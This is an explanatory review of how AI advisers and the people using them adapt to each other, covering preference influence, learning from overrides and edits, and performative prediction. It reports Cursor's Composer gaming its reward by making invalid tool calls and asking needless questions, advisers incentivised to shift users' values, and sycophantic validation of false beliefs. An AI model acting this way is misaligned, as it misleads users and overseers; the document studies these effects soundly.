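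Related experiments measure influence only while the advice is on the screen, so they don't show what the same people would choose later without help. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked 782 people to choose character traits for strangers' faces. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that went against stereotypes reversed the bias, though they had less influence. In hiring experiments described in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), people working with a moderately biased system matched its racial preferences almost exactly.

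Skilled people who can check their record may be harder to influence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards language models' predictions, but they also moved towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for that, the remaining shift towards the models was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a slight move away from the models to closing about 7% of the gap between the crowd's forecasts and the models' predictions, and the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

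The test was also early, with the second reading taken around February 2023, when forecasters had used ChatGPT for a couple of months at most. Spiro measured the pull with later models, which nobody could have consulted at the time. The forecasters were also more accurate than those models, so they had little reason to defer.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by contrast, reports that users' messages in a collection of real conversations became less conceptually diverse after new GPT versions appeared, and stayed that way. It interprets this as a feedback loop that reinforces users' beliefs. But the new versions may also have attracted different users or encouraged different uses, and people can ask about fewer things without changing their beliefs.

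### Which preferences should a system serve?

Unlike a belief about sad faces or dots, the weight that operators give to safety margin has no correct value to check it against. If the adviser can change that weight, its designers must decide which weight the adviser should follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states this problem formally. Standard methods score a system's actions with one fixed reward function. In the paper, the function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change, so the same person may score the same action differently at different times.

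If R is the reward from step t, designers could maximise any of these totals over H steps:

- initial preferences: the sum of R(t) judged by θ₀
- preferences held at the time: the sum of R(t) judged by θₜ
- final preferences: the sum of R(t) judged by θ_H

In the control room, θ is the weight w. Suppose that a year of recommending the faster plan A lowers w steadily from 0.6 to 0.4, while recommending plan B leaves it at 0.6. The average monthly scores over that year are then:

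| Preferences the adviser serves | Always recommend A | Always recommend B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Held at the time | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Final | 7.4 | 7.2 |

An adviser built to serve the operators' final preferences does best by changing them. One built to serve whatever preferences they have at the time does better with plan B over the first year. Plan A scores an average of 0.2 points a month lower than plan B in that year and 0.2 points a month higher afterwards, so the two plans are level after two years and plan A is ahead from then on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a simple case with one irreversible change of preferences. A system that looks far enough ahead will cause the change if the changed person would give higher scores in the long run.

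This can happen without anyone intending it. At the end of the year the operators rate plan A at 7.4, higher than they ever rated plan B, so the adviser appears well aligned. But it has been giving them the worse plan all along, judged by the weights they began with. It is also hard to justify comparing 7.4 with 7.2, because the comparison assumes that a point of satisfaction means the same before and after the change.

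Making the system optimize only for short-term results removes some of these incentives but creates others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts attention at first but erodes trust over time, so only a system that optimizes for long-term results has an incentive to avoid it.

Serving people's initial preferences can lock them into those preferences, even though it looks safer. If the operators had started at 0.4 and moved to 0.6 because of an accident at another plant, the adviser would keep recommending plan A. It might even have an incentive to persuade them to return to 0.4. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system serving his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

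A designer could instead serve the preferences people would hold if they reflected with good information and without bias. But somebody then has to decide what that reflection would conclude, which is the same question that was already in dispute. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either rewards questionable influence or is so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing.

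### Conversations that distort and please

Most evidence on values outside the laboratory comes from private chats. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They looked for three kinds of distortion: users forming false beliefs, handing moral judgements to the system, and handing over actions that ought to express their own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

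Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely reveals what a person values or does next. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, usually because the system validated what the user already thought. Signs of actual distortion were rarer, at 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. They found no distorted value judgements in this sample. However, their method could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values have really changed may not see a problem.

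In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, and those signs often included regret. User ratings therefore seem to be a poor warning signal until people notice that something has gone wrong, which is worrying if developers train models on them.

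The ratings don't prove that users preferred the distortion itself, because nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues, summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, gives some support to the idea that they did. Flattering AI responses made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, yet people trusted and preferred the systems that produced those responses.

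### How far this carries over to work teams

Mitchell and colleagues apply these findings to people who oversee AI agents, arguing that interactions that feel helpful can weaken the scepticism oversight needs. Sharma and colleagues' rates offer little direct support for this. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. But Sharma and colleagues screened out purely technical conversations before rating the rest, and a choice between throughput and margin could easily look technical. They also rated each conversation separately, so they would have missed a slight shift each month in how someone weighs the two.

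The laboratory results on beliefs probably overstate the risk in a plant that measures its own results. An alarm or a near miss may correct an operator who underestimates the danger of plan A, whereas Glickman and Sharot's participants could learn only from the classifier. A plant has no such protection for values, because no instrument can show that w ought to be 0.6. Colleagues might object to a change that a lone chat user would never question, but if the whole crew works with the same adviser, their weights may move together, leaving nobody to object. No study described here measured a work team's values before and after months with a model, so the drift from 0.6 to 0.4 remains hypothetical.

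### When a changed value is learning

The drift might also be an improvement. New operators often insist on wide margins because they don't yet know the column, and an adviser that showed them how much output this wasted would be teaching them something. Carroll and colleagues point out that people use educational assistants and therapy chatbots in order to be changed. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or lost skill as harmful in itself. In their view, people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars are no worse off, as long as their beliefs are accurate and their actions fit their values.

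We can't tell learning from manipulation by the size of a change, because participants in the dot task moved as far towards the truth with one algorithm as they moved away from it with another. Asking people whether they approve doesn't settle it either, because they judge by their own weights. Operators at 0.4 will endorse plan A, while those at 0.6 will object to it. Carroll and colleagues add that the same equations can describe a harmful influence or a welcome one, depending on the situation they are taken to represent, so mathematics alone may never be enough to identify the right objective.

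Comparison with a group that has no system is more useful. If operators on a similar column without the adviser also move from 0.6 to 0.4, perhaps because a new manager praises output, the adviser is probably not responsible. This comparison would show what caused the change, but not whether the change was good.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, unambiguous desirability. A system passes only if, under every set of preferences the person could come to hold, they would rate its results at least as highly as the results without it. Suppose that operators without an adviser would run a plan that scores 6 for both throughput and margin, and so 6 at any weight. Plans A and B both beat it at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so the test permits either. But if the operators would have run plan B anyway, plan A fails, because at a weight of 0.6 it scores 6.6 against 7.2. If they would have run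 plan A, plan B fails at 0.4. The test protects people from influence they might object to, but it favours whatever the plant was already doing.

Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people judge the change itself, not only its results. Before the adviser goes live, operators could write down which reasons for a lower weight they would accept. They might accept better data on how the column behaves near its limits, but probably not a year of the adviser putting the faster plan first.

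## How overrides, edits and approvals become training data

Operators who come to prefer the faster plan will accept it more often, and engineers will see those acceptances in the log when they next retrain the adviser. What the new version learns depends on how the engineers interpret the log. Most work on how models learn from users' decisions consists of theory, simulations and companies' accounts of their own products, and it rarely measures whether the users changed too.

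### One logged interaction

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, describe what a clinical system should log each time it gives advice. In their main example, the system recommends that a primary care clinician start a 67-year-old heart failure patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes hospital admission less likely. The clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The log entry would contain:

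- the situation, including the diagnosis and test results
- the recommendation
- the response (accept, modify or reject)
- what the clinician actually did
- who the clinician was and how the organisation is paid
- the outcome, such as whether the patient went into hospital within 90 days.

The learning system infers from this entry that the clinician preferred referral to starting the drug for this patient. Training then raises the score of referral relative to the drug for similar patients, so the next version is slightly more likely to recommend referral.

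The weakest step is inferring that the clinician chose referral because it was better for the patient. The clinician may have chosen it because they had never started a patient on the drug or had only four minutes left in the appointment. The patient's outcome can later help test the inference, but a patient who ends up in hospital after a referral might have gone there anyway.

### What each kind of response reveals

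An explicit rating, such as a choice between two drafts, is easy to interpret because the developer chose the question. But developers usually have to pay for it, and the rater has no use for either draft. People who edit or override a system's output need the result for their own work, so they have a reason to get it right.

A rejection alone shows only that someone didn't want the recommendation. Singh and colleagues therefore want the software to link each rejection to what the clinician did next, so that the learning algorithm has two options to compare. A modification gives even more information. An operator who halves a recommended steam cut indicates that some cut was right, but that the recommended one was too large, and roughly by how much.

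Silent acceptance is usually the least informative signal. In Singh and colleagues' example, one clinician accepts a recommended drug after checking the patient's kidney function and potassium, while another accepts it because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. Suppose the careful clinician accepts 90% of good recommendations and 20% of bad ones. Her acceptance multiplies the odds that a recommendation is good by 90/20, or 4.5. If the other clinician accepts 96% of the good ones and 94% of the bad ones, her acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.02. Training that weights the two acceptances equally will treat approvals given out of fatigue as endorsements.

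### From choices to scores

Developers commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a hidden score, R, and assumes that the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers fit the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The result is a reward model, which is trained on human choices to score outputs. Developers then use its scores to train another model.

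Singh and colleagues use their example to show how this can go wrong. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians lack the skill or confidence to start the drug, so they reject it and refer their patients instead. The best-fitting score for the drug is then about 0.85 points below the score for referral (ln(15/35) ≈ −0.85). A system that recommends the highest-scoring action will stop recommending the drug, even though it was the right treatment and the clinicians needed help starting it.

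They call this suppression bias. It is most likely for advice that is correct but difficult, which is where a good system could help most. It is also hard to undo, because clinicians can't accept a recommendation that the system no longer shows them.

Their remedy is to give more weight to the choices of capable clinicians:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(κ) × (R(a) − R(b)))), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁ × κ.

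Here κ is the clinician's estimated capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. A small β means the clinician's choices are close to a coin toss whatever the scores, so the learner infers little from them. The training objective also multiplies each choice's contribution by β, so when two options have equal scores, a clinician's choice pushes the scores apart in proportion to β².

Whether this rescues the drug depends on the numbers. Singh and colleagues give the clinicians who reject it a capability of about 0.2. Suppose the 15 who accept it have a capability of 0.9 and β₀ is 1.

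| β₁ | Pull towards referral (35 clinicians) | Pull towards the drug (15 clinicians) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 15 | Referral |
| 0.5 | 42 | 32 | Referral |
| 4 | 113 | 317 | Drug |

With these capabilities, β₁ has to be at least about 0.9 for the drug to win. Developers therefore have to decide how much capability should count, not just add it to the formula.

The system must also estimate each clinician's capability, and the proposed method is circular. The system rates clinicians as more capable the better its current reward model predicts their choices, uses those ratings to update the reward model, and repeats. If it begins with the majority's view that referral is better, the 35 clinicians who refer will look capable and the 15 who start the drug will look incompetent. The next update will give the majority even more weight.

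Singh and colleagues recognise this problem. They would base the first capability estimates on credentials and experience, then test the finished reward model against patient outcomes not used in its training. If the actions it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes, developers should reject it and start again. But clinicians may refer their sickest patients, which would make referral look harmful even when it was right. They therefore say that developers need methods for separating cause from correlation, and they name such methods but do not work them out. They also warn that if the experts share a bias, giving them more weight will amplify it.

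### Five reasons for an override

Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons for rejecting advice, including lack of skill, and argue that each should change a different part of the system.

| Type | Why the clinician departs from the advice | Example | Where the update should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something about the patient that the system does not | The patient admits to not taking a medication | The system's description of the patient |
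| Judgement | Has the same information but disagrees | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The reward model |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks the time, staff or tools | Counselling has to wait until next week | Nowhere; the learner should leave the case out |
| Protocol | Has to follow a rule of the clinic | A cardiologist must approve the treatment | The system's description of the organisation |
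| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to act on the advice | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug | The capability model, and possibly extra support for the clinician |

The extra support could be a note beside the recommendation, with confirmation that the patient's kidney function and potassium are within the safe range and a schedule for raising the dose. If the clinician learned to start the drug this way, the note could disappear. The clinician and the model would then both have adapted, and the model would still recommend the drug.

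Clinicians don't label their overrides, so software has to infer which of the five types each one is. It would use the alternative the clinician chose, the clinician's earlier overrides, any reason given, and what capable colleagues do in similar cases. The comparison with colleagues is risky because a doctor who is the first to notice a real problem with a drug will disagree with most experts, and the software may attribute the disagreement to a lack of skill. Singh and colleagues propose that the software assign probabilities to the five types instead of choosing one, which limits the damage from a wrong inference but doesn't remove it.

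The company Altitude developed the framework from its work in one live deployment. Validation of its predictions was still under way when Singh and colleagues published it, so the paper contains no evidence that the correction improves recommendations or patients' health. The paper is more convincing about what a simple learner would get wrong.

### Overrides as failures and as information

Singh and colleagues regard a clinician's override of an alert as expert information about what the system should have recommended. They cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. They reject as "exactly wrong" the usual interpretation that the alerts have failed because they are too frequent, unspecific or disruptive.

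Both interpretations can be true of the same system. If doctors dismiss 90% of a certain alert, developers can tell that it probably needs changing, but they learn little from the dismissals about what to replace it with. Singh and colleagues themselves describe alerts in acute care as a limited source of data, since each is usually a single yes-or-no event with no follow-up.

Singh and colleagues expect more from the care of chronic conditions, where the same clinicians see the same patients for years. By their illustrative estimate, a clinician with 200 patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, and 50 such clinicians would produce 500,000 to 750,000 log entries in six months. That volume makes the log attractive to developers, but it leaves clinicians little time for the careful judgement that is supposed to make the log valuable. At 500 recommendations a week, spending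 even ten seconds on each would take more than 80 minutes a week, and Singh and colleagues say that ten seconds of extra data entry per recommendation would be intolerable.

### Liability, workload and payment

Clinicians may also accept advice to protect themselves in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, described an experiment with mock jurors. It used two cases in which a radiologist missed a condition that an AI system had flagged. When the condition was a brain bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the plaintiff, and 78.7% did when it was a lung cancer.

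The experiment had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the plaintiff when no AI was involved, and half did when the AI had missed the bleed too. When participants in this last group also learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, only a third did.

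Reading a scan twice also seems to protect radiologists from blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up in which 75% of jurors faulted a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, while 53% faulted one who had read it twice. That gives radiologists a reason to check more carefully, but the second reading takes time that the AI was meant to save.

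The pressure to agree with a system may be weaker when its advice departs from normal practice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose of chemotherapy, all three groups rated accepting its advice as more reasonable than rejecting it, by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. When it had recommended a nonstandard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting the advice as about equally reasonable.

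These incentives could distort a log. Suppose a radiologist believes that 80 of 100 AI flags are false, but orders a follow-up scan for half of those 80 to be safe. If the software counts a follow-up scan as acceptance, the log will show 60% acceptance, although the radiologist agreed with only 20% of the flags. A model trained on that log would learn to raise more false alarms. But the experiments measured only how jurors and physicians judge hypothetical cases, not how often radiologists practise this kind of defensive medicine.

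The log may become evidence in a lawsuit. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, points out that developers can design both the medical advice and the record on which later liability depends. Clinicians who expect a lawyer to read their reasons for an override may give the most defensible reason instead of the true one. For example, Singh and colleagues would let clinicians select "not comfortable initiating" as a reason. That answer would help the learner recognise a capability override, but few doctors would want to explain it to a jury.

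Workload distorts acceptances as well as overrides. Singh and colleagues would discard an override made for lack of time, but their five types don't cover a clinician who accepts because checking would take too long. They suggest letting early data change the model only slightly, and watching for clinicians who give nearly the same response to everything. That monitoring would catch a clinician who always accepts, but probably not one who checks carefully in the morning and hardly at all by late afternoon.

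The same choice can mean different things depending on how a clinic is paid. If the clinic earns a fee for each visit, a referral brings in money, and nobody loses income when treatment starts late. If it is paid for getting patients' conditions under control, delay costs it money. Singh and colleagues therefore include the payment contract in the reward model, so the same action can score differently under different contracts.

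Singh and colleagues think payment changes clinicians' habits slowly, by determining which services a clinic builds and which skills its staff acquire, rather than from patient to patient according to insurance. A doctor may never have learned to start the drug because the clinic always earned money by referring patients. A single clinic's log can't then separate the effect of the contract from the effect of the clinic's capabilities, so developers would need to compare organisations. They conclude that payment for outcomes produces better training data. Altitude has an interest in that conclusion because its deployment is under such contracts. Paying clinics to reach a target could also distort choices by drawing effort towards patients who are already close to it.

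### Learning from edits

Writing assistants are an easier setting because the user's final text shows what the user wanted changed. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, aim to reduce how much users edit. They measure editing as the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) a user must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version.

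Their method leaves the language model unchanged. After a substantial edit, it prompts the model to describe the preference that would explain the change, such as a liking for bullet points, and stores the description with that document. For a new document, it retrieves the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier documents, merges them and adds the result to the prompt. Users can read and correct a stored description, which they can't do with a preference encoded in a model's weights.

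Gao and colleagues tested this over 200 rounds with GPT-4 simulating the user. Editing fell by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Those reductions were about 37% and 78% as large as the ones achieved by a version that was given the user's true preferences. Methods that inferred one preference for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning did, because the simulated user's style preferences differed by source.

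The simulated user always had clear preferences and never left a poor sentence unedited for lack of time. Gao and colleagues also had three people edit 20 outputs, but told them which preferences to apply. Neither test covered people editing to their own taste for months, or what happens when that taste shifts towards the assistant's style.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a developer can use the same edit as an example to imitate, as a comparison in which the edited version beats the original, or as a penalty equal to the amount of editing. They show that edits fit the Bradley-Terry model if people are suitably more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse.

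Whether a model is trained to imitate an edit or to treat it as a comparison matters when people correct only part of a problem. Suppose the right steam cut is 30% of the recommended one, and the operator halves the recommended cut. Imitating the edit would teach the adviser the wrong size, while treating it as a comparison would correctly teach it that half the recommended cut is better than the full cut.

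Misra and colleagues found a similar pattern for summaries with simulated users. Without training, a thorough editor had to make changes equal to about 94% of the draft's length. Training the model to imitate thorough users' edits reduced this to 54%. Imitating users who fixed only some of the faults left it at 93%, while training on those same edits as comparisons between the draft and the edited version reduced it to 83%. But comparisons from thorough users made the summaries worse than no training. Combining imitation and comparison during training reduced the figure to 21% with thorough users and 36% with partial ones. For emails, comparisons alone did at least as well as the combination.

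### Coding assistants trained on their users

Cursor, the company behind the coding tool of the same name, has described training models on its customers' responses while they work. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and offers it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the method in 2025 with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is p, showing it earns on average

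0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors.

This kind of training needs users' responses to the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next training step. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

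The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. They had fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, which helps someone trying to concentrate, but this doesn't show that the model had become better at writing code. The reward could also suppress correct but difficult advice, since a suggestion that only one programmer in five recognises as right will get a negative reward.

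In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor says it collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a test comparing versions on live users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without margins of error.

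Whether an edit remains in the code is a better signal than a click, because users have more time to notice bad code. But an edit can still remain because nobody checked it. A five-hour cycle also raises the problem that Bansal and colleagues found with updates, since it allows up to 33 versions a week. Each change may be small, but a user has little chance of learning where any one version fails.

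Composer also learned to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Because these requests carried no penalty, Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor caught the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and corrected the reward in both cases.

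Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice when a model stops helping. That is plausible for a coding assistant that keeps asking questions, but real users give less protection against behaviour they like or don't notice.

### How correcting a system affects the person who corrects it

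Giving feedback can also change how people see a system, even if the system doesn't use it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan tested this in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (July 2026), using systems that were always 80% accurate and never updated. In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which a supposed AI had marked human faces. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. The researchers told half of the participants that the system was learning from their answers.

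People who corrected the boxes thought the system had gotten worse, compared with those who only judged it right or wrong. Telling people that the system was learning made no detectable difference. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better after spending time fixing them.

According to the paper's abstract, correcting the system also lowered trust and estimates of accuracy, but this experiment gives that claim little support. The difference in estimated accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050), and the team classed it as not significant. The difference in trust was not significant either. An earlier study by the same team found both effects, but the new experiment isn't an independent replication because it reused that study's data for two of its four groups.

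In the other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, the system classified passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some participants could change the list of words that supposedly explained each classification. Being able to do so had no detectable effect on their trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy, and participants in every group came to think the system was improving. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the different results to subjectivity, since a face's location is a fact while the most relevant words are partly a matter of opinion. But the tasks also differed in length, material and the kinds of errors people saw, so the experiments don't show that subjectivity was the cause.

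If the effect on people who fix obvious errors is real, it would matter most for the operators who contribute the most useful corrections. They could come to believe that a model was getting worse when it had not changed, override more of its good advice, and so add mistaken overrides to the next training set. Honeycutt and colleagues did not test this last step, because no model in their experiments learned from participants' feedback.

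## What a model learns from behaviour it has already influenced

Engineers can train the first version of the control-room adviser on records from before it existed. By the time they train the second, operators have been running the column with the adviser's help for months. The steam cuts in the log, and the temperatures that followed, depend partly on what the first version recommended. Every later version also learns from data that an earlier one helped to produce.

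Most research on this feedback loop studies only how the model changes, and it usually assumes how people respond instead of measuring it.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In their example, a bank decides that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely. The bank's records then seem to confirm its estimate.

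Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. Ordinary retraining takes the data that arose under the current model and finds the best model for them:

next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ).

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

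In the simplest case, the model predicts a single number and the average outcome is m + e × prediction. Here m is what the average would be if the model predicted zero, and e is how strongly the outcome responds to the prediction. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the average of the data, so

next prediction = m + e × current prediction.

A stable prediction p must satisfy p = m + e × p, which gives p = m/(1 − e). Each retraining multiplies the distance from that point by e, so the predictions settle there if the size of e is below 1. With m = 10 and a first version that predicts 10, retraining gives:

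| e | Predictions of successive versions | Where they end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 … | 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 … | 6.67 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 … | They never settle |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 … | They grow without limit |

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data can shift for a given change in the model's parameters. γ is a lower bound on how steeply the loss curves upwards, and β is an upper bound on how fast its slope can change. In the simplest case, γ equals β and ε is the size of e, so the condition is again that the size of e is below 1.

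Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the model's prediction switches between 1 and 0, and this continues forever. The loss of a large neural network does not have the curvature that the theorem requires, so the guarantee of convergence does not extend to language models.

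### A stable model can still be wrong

Stability guarantees little, as the operators who habitually halved the recommended steam cuts show. Suppose engineers retrain the adviser to match the cuts that operators actually make. Then m = 0 and e = 0.5. If one version recommends a cut of 8 units, the next three recommend 4, 2 and 1. The only stable recommendation is no cut at all, which matches the operators' behaviour perfectly because half of zero is zero.

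Real operators would presumably notice and start cutting the steam on their own. If they cut it by 2 units plus half of whatever the adviser recommended, the stable recommendation would be 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. The formula doesn't account for the column, which determines whether 4 is the right cut.

If complacent operators accept every recommendation exactly as it stands, m = 0 and e = 1, so every recommendation is stable. The log then contains no corrections, and retraining returns whatever model the engineers started with. The engineers could easily mistake this for a sign that the adviser had finished learning.

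A stable model can also be wrong about the original task even though it accurately predicts what happens once people respond to its forecasts. Suppose a hospital ward would have ten emergencies a month without a forecast, and staff prevent one emergency for every two that the model predicts. The stable forecast is then 6.67, which matches the number of emergencies that occur (second row of the table). But ten patients a month still need help, so a manager who took 6.67 as the measure of need might cut the staff who were preventing the other 3.33.

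To see the difference, the manager would have to know what happens without the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework has no case in which the system is switched off, so it can be used to compare one deployed model with another but not to define the effect of deploying a model at all.

Developers could aim for the lowest error after deployment instead of stability. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that achieves this performatively optimal, and they use a biased coin to show that it may differ from the stable model. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.3 points. Retraining then settles on a forecast of about 64%, which matches the true chance. But the forecast with the lowest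 error is 75%, even though the true chance is then only 67.5%. The 75% forecast has a slightly lower average squared error (0.225 against 0.230) because it moves the chance of heads further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

A developer who minimises error on live users may favour a model because it makes those users more predictable. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it has influenced would not change it, and optimal if it has the lowest possible error on the data that results from its own use. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the model's influence is weak and the loss curves steeply, so the gap may often be small. Neither is necessarily good for the people it affects.

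Their framework also assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when a developer deploys it. Co-adaptation breaks that assumption because operators who have used the adviser for a year respond to a given recommendation differently from operators who started using it last week. As a result, e changes while the engineers are retraining the model.

### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

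Clinical warning models are performative by design, since hospitals use them to prevent the events they predict. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without help. Staff respond and prevent 30 of those cases. The records now show 20 patients who deteriorated and 80 apparent false alarms, including the 30 alerts that helped staff prevent deterioration.

A model trained only on these records would estimate the risk for such patients at 20% instead of 50%. If the software alerts staff only when the estimated risk is above 30%, the alerts for these patients stop. Staff no longer intervene, half the patients deteriorate, and the next retraining brings the alerts back. This is a clinical version of the example in which the model alternates between 1 and 0.

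Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call the change in the record a label inversion. They simulated its effects with data from intensive care patients in Boston. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death. To imitate the model's use in the next period, they changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

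In the mildest version, use of the model prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. Vaid and colleagues set the alert threshold so that the model always predicted 90% of deaths. After one retraining, false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors, which means specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who dies above a random survivor, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly levelled off after another round or so of retraining.

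The published version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. These percentages are relative, so the fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is at the top of the range.

That effect is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and they may not explain all of it. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, to represent people whom staff neglected because of the rating. Those patients looked healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to raise alerts for many more healthy-looking people. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining harms the model even without neglect, but their main figures include neglect. When they raised the share of prevented deaths from 5% to 50%, the average loss of specificity over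 all the retrainings grew only from 20% to 31%.

The damage can also spread to a model that no hospital has used. In a second simulation, a model that predicted kidney injury was already in use when developers began training a new one to predict death. Kidney injury had preceded 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data. When staff prevented half of the correctly predicted injuries, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63.

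Vaid and colleagues tried marking in the model's data which patients had received care because of a prediction, and also tried leaving those patients out. Neither method fully restored performance, and both require a record of which predictions clinicians acted on. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the team recommended that hospitals keep such records and that developers simulate their updating strategy at each site before using it there.

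### False alarms that make themselves true

A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. Doctors who believe it may offer comfort care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the patient's record, and retraining on that record makes similar mistakes more likely.

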